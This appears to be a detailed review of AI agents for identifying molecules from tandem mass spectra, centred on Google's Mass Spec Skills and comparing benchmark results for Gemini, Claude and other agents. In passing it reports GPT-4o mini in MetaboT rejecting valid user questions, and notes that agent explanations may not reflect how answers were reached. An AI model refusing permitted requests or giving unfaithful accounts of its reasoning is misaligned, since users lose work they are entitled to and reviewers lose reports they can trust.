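The right-hand column lists programs that could do each job, and Google may use others. Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes' *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier Models at 97% Accuracy* (2026), the fullest news account of the release, names the program behind any step. IT之家 says the process depends on exact mass calculation, searches of databases with millions of compounds, and simulated bond breaking. MetFrag, CFM-ID and ICEBERG all work by breaking bonds, so this description doesn't show which of them, if any, Google uses. If all the tools are open source, a commercial library such as NIST26 is probably not among them.

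A laboratory needs to know the programs' names because the programs fail on different samples. For example, SIRIUS rarely finds the right formula for potassium adducts, while the retrained MIST-CF rarely finds it for ions that have lost water. Their licences also differ, and companies have to pay for SIRIUS.

The mass tolerance the chemist states can change the result. Glucose, C6H12O6, has a protonated mass of 181.0707, about 7 ppm below the measured ion. The software leaves it off the list of formulas at 5 ppm but includes it at 10 ppm. The fragment at 138.0662 would rule glucose out anyway, because that fragment contains nitrogen, which glucose lacks. A spectrum with only one or two uninformative peaks might not rule it out.

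Noise removal also has to suit the tool that comes next. Removing weak peaks helps library matching but can harm SIRIUS's results. An agent that cleaned the spectrum once and passed the result to every tool would be discarding evidence. Good written instructions could prevent this, and a skill seems well suited to that kind of detail.

In the comparison step, Gemini could in principle correct a weakness of the tools. MetFrag, for example, scores theophylline too highly for the implausible four-bond route to the fragment at 138.0662. Gemini might discount that route, as a chemist would, if it has learned how this family of molecules breaks apart.

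The agent then puts the evidence into a report that a chemist can check. For the example, the report should show that theobromine explains the peak at 138.0662 by losing HNCO, which theophylline doesn't lose easily. It should also include a rarer isomer, 3,9-dimethylxanthine, which would probably lose HNCO too. The answer therefore stays at Level 3 on Schymanski's scale, even though theobromine is the most likely candidate.

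A chemist can also run single stages. IT之家 mentions removing noise from a spectrum, labelling its peaks and comparing isomers as everyday uses.

### When no database holds the compound

If no database lists the compound, Mass Spec Skills can't find its structure. IT之家 reports that the chemist instead gets a predicted formula, peak labels, a detailed table of annotations and any pieces of structure that the fragments support. This is usually Level 4 evidence, or Level 3 if the fragments point to one family of compounds.

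If PubChem had no entry for theobromine or any of its isomers, the report could still give the formula C7H8N4O2, label the first loss as HNCO and the second as carbon monoxide, and suggest that the molecule has an NH group next to a carbonyl (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen). The chemist would have to work out the rest of the structure.

Programs such as MS-GPT and GEMS propose whole molecules, but their first suggestions are usually wrong, even when the programs are given the correct formula. A correct formula and well-labelled fragments may be more useful to a chemist than a complete structure that is probably wrong, so it is defensible for Mass Spec Skills not to generate structures.

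A missing compound is more of a problem when the database contains its isomers, because one of them will always rank first and the agent has to notice that even the best one fits badly. EconoTimes says the process produces candidates for a chemist to assess and doesn't confirm a new molecule. That is the right way to treat the output, but it leaves the chemist to spot the bad fit.

### Access and source code

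To use the tool, a scientist downloads the Antigravity app and installs the Mass Spec plugin. Companies can sign in with Google Cloud credentials. Google is offering 10,000 scientists six free months of its highest usage tier, subject to an eligibility check, according to IT之家.

It is less clear whether the code for Mass Spec Skills is public. The IT之家 article says only that the underlying tools are open source, although an AI-generated summary attached to it calls the product itself open source. Google keeps a public repository of science skills under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse and change the code, but an announced skill may not be in it. When Park looked on 4 November, the repository held skills for querying PubChem and the drug database ChEMBL but not the RDKit-based skills that Google had announced the day before.

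The distinction affects how thoroughly other groups can check the results. A group with the scripts and the list of tools could rerun the test and remove one component at a time. If it had only the plugin, it could measure the whole system but might struggle to work out which part produced the result.

### The 100-spectrum test

DeepMind tested the lightweight Gemini 3.8 Flash and the larger Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon on 100 spectra. EconoTimes reports that the compounds came from the Enamine REAL collection in MoNA, the free spectral library, that DeepMind left out spectra with too few useful fragments, and that it confirmed PubChem listed every structure. Enamine is a chemical supplier, and REAL is its catalogue of compounds it can make to order by joining building blocks it has in stock.

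Each spectrum got three attempts, and an answer had to match the structure exactly to count as correct. Runs longer than an hour counted as failures, but DeepMind excluded temporary infrastructure and quota errors from the results.

| Model | No web, no skills | Web only | Web and skills | Cut in generated tokens with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Below 4% | Below 25% | About 97% | Nearly fourfold |
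| Gemini 4 Argon | Below 4% | About 67–75% | About 97% | Half |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Below 4% | About 67–75% | About 97% | Nearly one-fifth |

Tokens here are the pieces of text that a model generates, so the figures leave out the skill instructions that the models had to read. The savings probably come from work that the models no longer have to improvise, such as writing their own code to compute masses. Flash, which did worst without the skills, saved the most.

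If 97 of 100 answers are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 92% to 99%. Counting all 300 attempts as independent would narrow it to about 94–98%, but a model that misreads a spectrum once will probably misread it again, so the wider interval is safer. Both intervals account only for chance variation in which compounds were sampled from a group of similar ones, so they don't indicate how accurate the answers would be for samples of soil bacteria or urine.

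The score also depends on how DeepMind combined the three attempts. EconoTimes gives the web-only failures as a share of attempts, which suggests that DeepMind averaged the results. If one success in three had been enough, a model that was right 69% of the time could have scored 97%, since 1 − 0.31³ is 0.97. It is also unclear what counted as an "exact match". MS/MS can't normally distinguish mirror-image molecules, so either the scoring ignored handedness or few of the compounds had mirror-image forms.

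Excluding quota errors could have raised the score slightly. Long, difficult runs use more quota than easy ones, so some of the excluded attempts may have been on harder spectra. Counting timeouts as failures would lower the score.

### From 97% to "better than established software"

Set beside MIST's 40.3% on MassSpecGym's lists of isomers and CSI:FingerID's 49.6% on the 2016 contest spectra, 97% looks like a huge advance. But concluding that Mass Spec Skills is better than established software requires all of the following to be true:

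- The agent worked the answers out from the spectra and did not find the test compounds' own records.
- It had to choose from candidate lists about as difficult as those in the other tests.
- SIRIUS, MetFrag or a similar program would have scored lower on the same 100 spectra.
- The spectra resemble the ones that laboratories need to identify.

The agents may have been able to look up the answers, because they had web access when they scored 97% and MoNA is free to search and download. If an agent could search MoNA with the test spectrum, it would find that same spectrum, with a similarity of 1 and the compound's name attached. The skills' own library search poses the same risk if the library includes MoNA's Enamine spectra. Neither news account reports whether DeepMind first removed the test spectra from the library, as Li and colleagues did in their study.

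IT之家 describes the web access in the web-only test as "restricted", without saying what DeepMind blocked. EconoTimes says only that the models had internet access. If the restriction covered MoNA and every copy of its data, most of the concern disappears. It would also need to stop agents from using PubChem to narrow the candidates, because PubChem's pages for some compounds show measured spectra and credit MoNA as the source. An agent choosing among a thousand isomers could favour the few with measured spectra, which would narrow the choice considerably without interpreting any fragments.

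All three models scored below 4% without web access or skills, so they can't simply have memorised the spectra during training. With web access alone, Argon and Carbon scored 67–75%, well above what specialised programs achieve on MassSpecGym. They may have written good analysis code, the compounds may have been easy, or they may have found helpful records. If the records had been easy to reach, though, one might expect two such capable models to miss fewer than a quarter of the compounds. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but DeepMind could settle this by listing the sites it blocked and the contents of the library.

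Choosing the right structure is harder when there are more isomers to choose from, and PubChem lists from a handful to tens of thousands for a given molecular formula. Neither news account gives the number of candidates in DeepMind's test.

Make-to-order compounds could be easier or harder to identify than average. Suppliers often join two building blocks with an amide bond, which tends to break in the collision chamber. N-benzylbenzamide, a simple molecule of this type with a protonated mass of 212.1070, produces a fragment at m/z 105.0335 from one half and another at 91.0542 from the other, so a chemist can identify both halves. An isomer with a carbon moved from one half to the other would produce fragments with different masses.

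Small changes within one half are much harder to detect. A methyl group added to one of the rings can take three positions, giving three isomers whose spectra may be nearly identical. Catalogues of this kind contain many such sets, because a supplier that stocks one version of a building block often stocks the others. Confusing similar compounds in this way caused many of the errors in Li and colleagues' library test, even though the test compared measured spectra with each other. An exact-match rate of 97% from fragments alone would therefore be remarkable. It would be easier to explain if PubChem held few close isomers of the test compounds, or if the agent used information besides the spectrum.

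The accounts give no score for SIRIUS, MetFrag or any other program running alone on the 100 spectra. They compare Gemini without tools, Gemini with the web, and Gemini with the web and the skills. This comparison shows how much the skills help Gemini, but without scores for the programs alone, it can't show how much Gemini improves on their results.

The results published so far are consistent with Gemini contributing either a little or a lot to the 97% accuracy. A script with no language model could test this by running the same programs in a fixed order, with the same databases and tolerances, and reporting the top candidate. If the script scored 95%, Gemini would have added two points of accuracy and would be useful mostly for convenience, whereas a score of 50% would mean that Gemini's choices matter a great deal.

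The 40.3% and 49.6% can't substitute for that script's results because they come from other compounds and other candidate lists. Even the parody program MAD HATTER reached 97.6% on its own test. A fair test of SIRIUS on the Enamine spectra would also need care, because its developers may have trained it on public spectra that include them.

Mass Spec Skills would be easier to compare with other software on a public benchmark such as *MassSpecGym*, whose fixed test set any group can use, than on the 100 spectra DeepMind chose. An agent with open web access could look up the MassSpecGym answers too, so a fair test would have to run offline or against a controlled copy of the databases.

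**Resemblance to real samples.** One strength of DeepMind's test is its use of make-to-order compounds. Few papers mention them, so ranking candidates by citations would have helped little. It would have helped more in the 2016 contest, which had many well-known molecules.

In other respects the selection made the task easier, because it admitted only spectra with enough fragments from compounds listed in PubChem. A laboratory can't know beforehand whether PubChem lists its unknown, and many of its spectra will have few fragments. Suppose that out of 1,000 spectra, 400 have too few fragments and another 200 come from compounds that PubChem lacks. Only the remaining 400 meet the conditions of the test. At 97% accuracy the agent would get 388 of them right, or about 39% of the total. These proportions are invented, and real ones will vary widely between samples, but the 97% applies at most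 to the spectra that would have qualified for the test.

### A small model that matched the large ones

Whatever the reason for the high scores, comparing the three models with each other is safer than comparing them with SIRIUS, because all three were given the same test. With web access alone, Flash was right on fewer than 25% of attempts, at least 40 percentage points behind Argon and Carbon. With the skills added, the gap disappeared. Flash with the skills was right on 97% of attempts, compared with at most about 75% for either larger model without them. With 100 spectra, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

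The models that tied at 97% may still differ in accuracy. When two models each get 97 of 100 right, the margin of error on the difference is about five points either way, or somewhat less because they worked on the same spectra. All three models were also close to the maximum score, where a test can't distinguish good models from better ones. Argon or Carbon might still do better on spectra with several near-identical isomers or no correct candidate.

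For compounds that are listed in PubChem and fragment well, the tools and instructions mattered more than the size of the model. If DeepMind blocked the test records, a laboratory with many spectra of such compounds has good reason to try Flash first. Otherwise, the skills may mainly have helped a small model look up answers as well as a large one. That would still save effort on known compounds, but it would be little evidence that the small model can interpret a new spectrum.

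## What a language model adds to the accuracy of the tools it runs

All three Gemini models scored about 97% once they had the skills, so the tools and instructions clearly matter. The language model's contribution is harder to determine because it can help in several ways at once, and a laboratory could get some of that help from ordinary software.

| Possible contribution | Example | Experiment that would isolate it |
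|---|---|---|
| Recalling known compounds | The model sees the formula C8H10N4O2 and answers caffeine | Take away the tools and compare famous compounds with obscure ones, or hide the peaks |
| Choosing tools | It picks MIST-CF for a potassium adduct and SIRIUS for an ion that has lost water | Run the same tools in a fixed order |
| Re-ranking candidates | It moves theobromine above theophylline because of the fragment at m/z 138.0662 | Give the model and an ordinary scoring program the same list |
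| Explaining the evidence | It reports which neutral loss supports theobromine | Give chemists answers with and without explanations, and count the errors they catch |

DeepMind added all the skills at once, so its test can't separate these contributions. Asher and colleagues came closer to separating them by giving one model the same 100 spectra several times and adding tools one by one.

### Claude with tools added one at a time

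The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the spectra came from the MassSpecGym test set. Half the spectra were of well-documented compounds, which have a common name and at least 100 linked papers in PubChem. The other half were of undocumented compounds, which have no linked papers and only a systematic chemical name. Asher and colleagues paired each undocumented compound with a documented one that had a similar precursor m/z and number of peaks, and usually the same adduct and instrument. A gap in accuracy between the two groups is therefore unlikely to be due to one group's spectra being harder.

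Claude received the peaks and the correct formula and had to return five ranked structures. It had no web access and couldn't run code, so it couldn't look up the answers. When it had tools, it was instructed to write down its own guess before using them, because reading a list of plausible structures would influence that guess.

It could use up to three kinds of tool:

- **Peak annotation** gives each peak a formula that fits within the formula of the whole molecule.
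- **Spectrum simulation**, by GLACIER, predicts the spectrum of a structure that Claude is considering.
- **Structure generation** proposes candidates from the spectrum. The generators were FRIGID, MS-GPT and LSM-GEN. LSM-GEN belongs to Matterworks, the company where all of the paper's authors work, and its design is not public.

| Set-up | Top-1, documented compounds | Top-1, undocumented compounds |
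|---|---|---|
| Claude without tools | 52% | 2% |
| Claude with peak annotation | 62% | 2% |
| Claude with annotation and simulation | 56% | 2% |
| Claude with both and FRIGID | 68% | 12% |
| Claude with both and MS-GPT | 86% | 26% |
| Claude with both and LSM-GEN | 80% | 38% |
| FRIGID alone | 24% | 6% |
| MS-GPT alone | 48% | 18% |
| LSM-GEN alone | 60% | 32% |

Before it had a structure generator, Claude identified one of 50 undocumented compounds, because annotation and simulation can only test structures and Claude almost never thought of the right one itself. On documented compounds, adding annotation raised the number of correct answers from 26 to 31, and adding simulation then lowered it to 28. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

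A generator also helped Claude settle on an answer within its token limit. Without tools, Claude reached the limit first for 54% of the undocumented compounds, compared with only 6% when it used LSM-GEN. In those cases, it had to answer from the analysis it had done so far.

### Recall or reasoning from the spectrum

The drop from 52% to 2% suggests that Claude mostly recognised compounds it had read about. The undocumented spectra contained usable information, since LSM-GEN alone identified 32% of them. The generators also did worse on undocumented compounds, but their accuracy fell by a factor of two to four, compared with 26 for Claude.

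Earlier language models did worse. *How well can off-the-shelf LLMs elucidate molecular structures from mass spectra* (2026) tested four of them on MassSpecGym with step-by-step reasoning. Asher and colleagues report that none had the right structure among its first ten suggestions, whereas a model trained on spectra did 4.25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 may do better partly because it is newer, but the choice of compounds also matters. Of the 2,982 compounds in the benchmark's test set, only 268 have 100 or more linked papers, and 1,290 have none. Half the compounds in Claude's test were well known, so its average of 27% without tools would probably be much lower on the whole set.

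Language models can sometimes work out structures from spectra they can't have memorised. David Kamber's *Making Claude a Chemist* (2026), an Anthropic white paper, gave the older Claude Opus 4.7 fifteen nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) problems. The compounds came from papers posted after the model's training data ended. Without tools, Claude found the published structure of every compound in at least two of three attempts. Asher and colleagues suggest that NMR is easier to reason about because each signal depends mainly on an atom's immediate surroundings. In a mass spectrometer's collision chamber, charges move and atoms rearrange, so the same small group of atoms can produce different fragments in different molecules.

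Claude may also have read some of the test spectra. For 31 of the 100 compounds, PubChem's pages list the five tallest peaks of measured MS/MS spectra as text. Without tools, Claude identified 61% of those compounds and 12% of the rest, or 72% and 32% among documented compounds alone. The generators showed no such difference, so these spectra don't seem to have been easier to interpret. But compounds with published spectra may also be better known, even among the documented ones. Asher and colleagues call the exposure only a partial explanation.

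A further control, giving Claude the formula with no peaks or with the peaks of a different molecule, would separate recall from reasoning more directly. If Claude still named half the documented compounds, the spectrum would have contributed very little. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a similar test on MAD HATTER, which was right 71.0% of the time with empty spectra. The experiments on Claude always included the real peaks, so the 52% could come largely from knowing which well-known compound has a given formula.

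### Why the list of candidates limits the agent

Ranking can put the right structure first only if it is among the candidates. For the undocumented compounds, LSM-GEN's lists included the right structure for 20 of the 50 spectra. Claude ranked it first for 19 of those, so perfect ranking would have added only one more correct answer.

Asher and colleagues conclude that Claude is an effective re-ranker. When the right structure was on a generator's list, Claude put it first for 67–95% of undocumented compounds and 93–97% of documented ones. For undocumented compounds, though, this was only a small improvement on the generators' own rankings. LSM-GEN had already ranked 16 of 20 correct structures first, and Claude raised that to 19. Claude ranked four more correct structures first with MS-GPT and three more with FRIGID. Gains of three or four spectra out of 50 are too small to rule out chance,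 even though results improved with all three generators.

The gains on documented compounds were much larger, but most did not come from re-ranking. The published percentages make it possible to count where Claude's correct answers came from:

| Generator | Right structure ranked first by the generator alone | Right structure anywhere on its list | Claude's correct answers from the list | Claude's correct answers not on the list |
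|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRIGID | 12 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 14 | 20 |
| MS-GPT | 24 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 28 | 15 |
| LSM-GEN | 30 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 31 | 9 |

With MS-GPT, for example, Claude got 43 documented compounds right, 19 more than MS-GPT alone. Four of the 19 came from better ranking, and Claude added the other 15 structures itself. It probably recalled them, because it hardly ever found an undocumented structure that its generator had missed. The improvement in the combined score, from 33% for MS-GPT alone to 56% with Claude, therefore comes mostly from documented compounds.

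PubChem listed every compound in DeepMind's test, so a database search could supply the right structure each time, and the agent's task was to rank it first. The score without web access or skills was below 4%, which is about what one would expect, given Claude's 2%, for make-to-order compounds that few papers mention.

Asher and colleagues list several limits to their own experiment:

- The number of papers only approximates what Claude has read. The undocumented compounds are in PubChem, so it may have seen them too.
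- They tested one model at one date, without varying the token allowance, and Claude Opus 5 isn't the strongest model on every scientific task.
- All three generators used an encoder trained on close relatives of the test compounds, especially the documented ones, which probably raised their scores.
- The agent cost about twenty times as much per correct answer as a generator alone.

They also could not match collision energy, which was typically 45 electronvolts for the documented compounds and 30 for the undocumented ones. That difference seems too small to explain a 50-point gap, given how well the generators did on the undocumented spectra.

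### Crucible: using tools well and ignoring their results

In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 1,078 chemistry tasks, from designing molecules to planning reactions and interpreting measurements. The agents worked offline with 75 specialist tools. The best model, GLM-5.3, earned 54.5% of the available credit with the tools and 23.9% without them.

The benchmark includes 60 MS/MS spectra from MassSpecGym, again with the formula supplied. It reports only one combined score for these and 90 structure problems that use NMR data. The highest combined score was 58.7%, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the lowest was 22.7%. The highest score is equivalent to solving about 88 of the 150 tasks, so a model could reach it on the NMR problems alone, without identifying any MS/MS spectra. On analysis tasks in general, the most common error was a structure with the right formula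 but the wrong connectivity.

In one of the published MS/MS examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro combined recall and reasoning to propose a structure for an unknown with the formula C32H37N7O5 and a precursor at m/z 600.2929. It had tools for annotating peaks and scoring candidates, but no database of structures. It compared the unknown with dabigatran etexilate, a blood thinner with the formula C34H41N7O5. The unknown had two fewer carbons and four fewer hydrogens, so the model proposed the same drug without its ethyl ester group.

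The scoring tool scored another isomer slightly higher than DeepSeek's candidate, 0.907 to 0.892. DeepSeek correctly ranked its own candidate first, based on evidence from the spectrum: the fragment at m/z 434.2205 matched the loss of a piece that this candidate contained intact. But four versions of the molecule with different arrangements of the six-carbon chain had tied exactly in the scoring tool, so the fragments couldn't show which was right. DeepSeek probably chose among those four by drawing on what it already knew about the drug.

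In another structure task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next checked its preferred candidate with a tool, which showed that the candidate had the wrong molecular formula. The model still ranked it first, calling it the "most plausible real compound", and ranked a candidate with the correct formula second. A very simple script would have discarded the candidate with the wrong formula.

Tools also widened the differences between models in Crucible. Scores ranged from 13% to 24% without tools and from 30% to 55% with them. In DeepMind's test, the skills instead brought a small model level with two larger ones, though all three scored near the maximum. One possible reason is that skills include written instructions for the task, whereas Crucible's agents had to work out for themselves how to use the tools. If so, good instructions can partly make up for a weaker model's judgement.

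### Other agents for mass spectrometry

Several groups have built agents that cover more of the work than Asher and colleagues' experiment did. Wang, Patan and colleagues (2026) built one for GNPS2, the successor to the GNPS platform, to find the products that the body makes from drugs. *MSAgent* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to more than 50 tools. MS4MS, MetaboAnnotate and MetaboT each divide the work among several agents. The details below about the GNPS2 agent, MS4MS and MetaboAnnotate come from Asher and colleagues.

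| Agent | Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNPS2 agent | One model with tools for aligning spectra, listing formulas and structures, and checking mass, adduct and retention time | Drug metabolites in measured data | Several new annotations, later confirmed experimentally |
| MSAgent | One model with more than 50 tools | Ranking structures for the CASMI 2016 and 2022 contests | Mean reciprocal rank more than 10% higher |
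| MS4MS | A specially trained model, with one agent for formulas and one for library search | MassSpecGym test set | 92.0% of formulas correct |
| MetaboAnnotate | Several agents and a vote among three in-silico fragmentation tools | CASMI 2016 and 2022 | 36.5% and 28.2% Top-1 |
| MetaboT | Six agents that turn questions into database queries | 49 questions about plant compounds | 83.7% of queries correct |

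These percentages measure different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the agents. The GNPS2 result is the most convincing demonstration because the compounds were real unknowns and experiments confirmed them. It shows that an agent can be part of a successful discovery, but not how often the agent's other proposals were wrong or whether the same tools would have found those metabolites without a language model.

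MSAgent's main measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the correct structure. Moving that structure from second place to first raises the value for a spectrum from 0.5 to 1. MSAgent improved or kept the position of the correct structure in 95% of cases. If the comparison is with the tools' own ranking, this is useful evidence that the language model rarely makes the ranking worse. But Asher and colleagues describe the comparison as one against GPT-4o without tools. That would be much weaker evidence of what the language model adds, because tools usually help whoever runs them.

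Contest compounds are also a poor test of re-ranking by a language model. Many are well known, and a model trained on text about them may rank the famous candidate higher for the same reason that MAD HATTER did. MSAgent's gains on CASMI would be more persuasive if they held for compounds that nobody has written about.

MS4MS predicts 92.0% of formulas correctly on MassSpecGym, compared with 50.5% for MIST-CF. But MS4MS also searches spectral libraries and reasons about the similar compounds it finds. The benchmark's spectra are public, so the comparison is fair only if those libraries exclude the test compounds. Compounds with different structures can also share a formula, so a correct formula isn't enough to identify the structure.

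MetaboAnnotate decides by vote, so if two of three programs choose theobromine and the third chooses paraxanthine, it picks theobromine. It scored 36.5% on CASMI 2016, while CSI:FingerID alone scored 49.6% on the contest's positive-ion spectra when given the correct formula. The two tests may have used different candidates and information, so the lower score doesn't prove that voting is worse, but it does show that adding several agents doesn't guarantee a better result than one good program.

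MetaboT answers questions about annotations that other software has already made. Bekbergenova, Pradi and colleagues (2026) connected it to a database of 1,600 plant extracts. If a chemist asks which compounds SIRIUS annotated in the plant *Tabernaemontana coffeoides*, its agents look up the plant's identifier, write a query in the database's language and return 728 compounds. If SIRIUS misidentified one of them, MetaboT will repeat the error.

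Here the way the developers organised the agents made a large difference. GPT-4o wrote 8.2% of the queries correctly when it worked alone, even with a description of the database, and 83.7% as part of MetaboT. A smaller version, GPT-4o mini, wrote only 12.2% correctly in the same system, often because it rejected valid questions at the start. The test probably favoured MetaboT somewhat, since Bekbergenova and colleagues produced the reference answers by correcting MetaboT's first drafts, but this is unlikely to explain the 75-point gap.

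Asher and colleagues point out that these studies compare a complete agent with an outside method, or with a language model that has lost all its tools at once, so they don't show which part of the system improved the result. The models without tools were also older or smaller than Claude Opus 5, which makes the benefit of tools look larger than it might be today.

### Whether the explanations are reliable

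An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't change the first-ranked structure, because it gives a chemist something to check. Yu, Jeong and colleagues stress in *AI-Assisted Molecular Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* (2026) that a plausible structure needs further evidence before it is a defensible annotation. An agent could help by pointing out that several isomers fit equally well, or that the answer depends on an uncertain adduct.

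*Explainable Molecular Structure Inference from GC--MS with Diffusion Models and LLM Reranking* (2026) describes one design for spectra of compounds that vaporise easily. A generator proposes ten structures. A language model compares each with the molecular mass, the main fragments and the likely neutral losses, then gives it a confidence score based on the evidence for and against it. The language model also repairs chemically invalid structures, so a better final answer could come from the repairs or the new ranking. Separating the two effects would require reranking the original ten structures without repairs.

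Confidence scores are useful only if they are higher for better answers. MSAgent reports a correlation of 0.438 between its confidence and the quality of its answers, compared with −0.219 for GPT-4o without tools, which tended to be more confident when its answers were worse. MSAgent's scores are clearly better, but many of its confident answers would still be wrong at that correlation.

A fluent explanation may also not reflect how the agent reached its answer. If an agent recognised theobromine from its formula and then found a fragment that supports it, the report would look the same as if the agent had started from the fragment. A tester could check by removing the peak at m/z 138.0662 and asking again. If the agent gave the same structure with the same confidence, the peak would have played little part in its decision. Neither the experiments on Claude nor Crucible included this test,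 so they can't show how faithfully an agent's report describes its reasoning.

### Could a fixed script do as well?

A script that runs the same programs in a set order and applies the same rules to every spectrum could do much of what the agents do. A vote among three programs takes only a few lines of code, and a formula check would have prevented Qwen's error every time.

Scripts can also re-rank candidate compounds. The bond-breaking check that Xue and colleagues added to their system improved the ranking without a language model. *MS-AGG* (2026) learns how to combine the scores of annotation tools to improve the ranking. A trained combination like this may provide much of the benefit an agent gets from weighing one tool against another, provided that the training spectra resemble the laboratory's own.

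For compounds in PubChem, a simple script can substitute even for Claude's recall, by adding the most-cited isomers to the candidate list or favouring them in the ranking. PubChem's default order alone gave the right compound for 50.0% of MassSpecGym's lists of isomers. Claude scored 52% on documented compounds, but in a different test with no candidate list, so the two figures don't show which is better. They suffice to show that a model can score about 50% without interpreting any fragments, and that a script could have the same bias towards famous compounds.

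The case for an agent is stronger when a spectrum doesn't fit the expected procedure. If a laboratory labels sodiated caffeine as a protonated molecule, a script searches for the wrong formulas and returns poor matches. An agent might respond to the poor matches by repeating the search for a sodium adduct. A programmer could add a rule to try every common adduct, but each new kind of problem would need another rule, and few laboratories can predict them all.

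An agent can also use information that isn't in a fixed format. A chemist might mention that a patient takes dabigatran etexilate, that the sample came from urine, and that an earlier run showed a loss of 28. The agent could then look for products of that drug and treat the loss as ethylene. Scripts for drug metabolism can do this if someone enters the parent drug, but they can't read laboratory notes. MetaboT gives the clearest evidence for this kind of benefit, although its task was finding existing annotations.

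Asher and colleagues' experiment offers less support for the idea that an agent chooses tools well. Claude had only a few tools to choose from, and with a generator it usually answered after about three calls. A test of tool choice would need spectra for which different programs work best, such as a mixture of potassium adducts and ions that have lost water. It would then compare the agent with a simple rule that sends each adduct to the program that works better for it.

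The evidence lacks a comparison between an agent and a good script with the same tools, databases and candidate structures. Both should run offline on the same spectra, including spectra of obscure compounds and of some compounds missing from the database. The script should combine scores from several programs, try the common adducts and reject structures with the wrong formula. If it ran only one program, such as MetFrag, the agent could beat it simply because several programs work better together. Testers could then swap in the wrong spectra to measure how much the agent or the script relies on recall or on the candidate list.

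A hundred spectra might be enough to detect a large advantage. If the agent and the script chose different structures for 20 of them, and one was correct each time, the agent would have to be right on at least 15, a lead of ten percentage points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A difference would be harder to detect on an easy test. If a script scored 92% on DeepMind's 100 spectra, an agent's 97% could still be due to chance, so the comparison would need more spectra or harder ones.

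## Running an agent in a laboratory: labour, cost, repeatability and review

Many laboratories already use something close to such a script. Before a library search, software has to turn a raw instrument file with thousands of scans into a list of features. *Mass spectrometry data processing in MZmine 3* (2023) calls such data "practically impossible to investigate manually". Several established programs produce this list and then run the library and database searches without a language model.

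### Workflow software

MZmine, an open-source program with a graphical interface, finds the peaks in each scan and joins peaks of the same m/z in successive scans into features. It groups the isotopes and adducts of one compound, aligns features across samples, and looks again for weak signals it missed in some of them. Then it compares the MS/MS spectra with a library. MZmine reads most common library formats, according to LIPID MAPS's *MZmine*, so it can search NIST's library or a laboratory's own. The user can save every step and setting in a batch file and run it on the next hundred samples. *Reproducible mass spectrometry data processing and compound annotation in MZmine 3*, by Heuckeroth, Damiani and colleagues, gives a protocol for this.

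| Software | What it automates | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| MZmine | Everything from raw data to library matches, with export to GNPS and SIRIUS | A good grasp of the settings; no programming |
| MS-DIAL | Much the same, and it can separate the mixed spectra that result when an instrument fragments many ions at once | A good grasp of the settings; no programming |
| GNPS2 workflows | Library search and molecular networking on a server, through a web browser | Files in an open format, a table of samples, sensible score thresholds |
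| patRoon | Links other programs into one chain: features, formulas, ranking by MetFrag or SIRIUS, and a report | Programming in R, and installing the programs it calls |
| Compound Discoverer | Thermo Fisher's drag-and-drop chain from features to formulas, mzCloud matches and likely drug metabolites | A paid licence and, in practice, Thermo Fisher instruments |

MS-DIAL is less tied to one manufacturer. BioNovoGene, a company that makes similar tools, lists seven instrument makers whose data it supports.

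Most of the skill lies in choosing the settings. If theophylline and paraxanthine leave the column six seconds apart, a program that expects broad peaks may merge them into one feature, because they have the same m/z. Every later step will then treat them as one compound. Setting the noise threshold too high removes compounds with weak signals, while setting it too low fills the feature list with noise.

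patRoon is the closest of these programs to a script that could fairly be compared with an agent, because it can apply several methods to every feature using the same rules.

### What an agent takes over

MZmine's developers now offer their own AI layer, mzassist, which their company mzio launched in 2026. Tomáš Pluskal and colleagues founded mzio to commercialise the volunteer-built software, LabRulez reports. SelectScience's *mzassist adds AI to mass spectrometry* describes mzassist as a vendor-neutral control layer for workflows, parameter optimisation and data control. This suggests that it mainly helps process whole datasets, whereas Mass Spec Skills proposes structures from MS/MS spectra, so a laboratory might well want both. mzio is also developing a system to compare new data automatically with large archives, which should reduce manual curation, according to SelectScience's *mzio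 announces new funding to develop AI-powered FAIR-MS at ASMS 2026*.

The clearest saving of labour is in installation. A newcomer can spend days getting SIRIUS, MetFrag, a library and the code that links them to work together. *谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具* (杨, 2026) reports that Mass Spec Skills takes over this work and writes up the evidence. An agent that can run commands can also handle file conversion, a common nuisance because instrument makers use their own formats and many tools read only open ones.

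Letting an agent choose the settings is riskier. *MSRyzen* (2026) presents an agent that tunes the settings of existing programs for protein research. The agent recovered significantly more protein forms under the same strict statistical cutoffs. Decoys work well for proteins, so they provided a reliable check on whether a new setting had improved the results. Error estimates are weaker for small molecules, so an agent that tuned a library search to produce as many annotations as possible might just accept more wrong ones.

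Someone therefore still has to choose the limits, or at least check them. Scripps AI Enablement's *Identify an unknown compound from an MS/MS spectrum*, a recipe for running a library search with an AI assistant, sets them in its prompt. The assistant must drop spectra with fewer than five peaks and report how many it dropped. For an exact identification, it keeps matches with a precursor within 0.01 Da, a score of at least 0.7 and at least six matched peaks. Those limits are reasonable in general but would fail for the earlier caffeine example. The assistant would discard the three-peak caffeine spectrum before searching, and the 0.01 Da tolerance, which is 51 ppm at m/z 195, is wide enough to admit 9-aminoacridine.

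No agent of this kind does the bench work. People still have to collect and extract the samples, run blanks to reveal contamination, calibrate the instrument, and buy and measure the reference standards. They also have to decide which of several thousand features matter to the study.

### Cost per spectrum

Asher and colleagues calculated the cost of their experiments with Claude Opus 5 from the August 2026 list price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million generated. They added the rent of a graphics processor at about $4.10 an hour.

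| Set-up | Per spectrum | 5,000 spectra | Per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-GPT alone | $0.04 | $200 | $0.11 |
| Claude with MS-GPT | $1.15 | $5,750 | $2.05 |
| Claude with FRIGID | $1.52 | $7,600 | $3.80 |
| Claude without tools | $1.27 | $6,350 | $4.70 |

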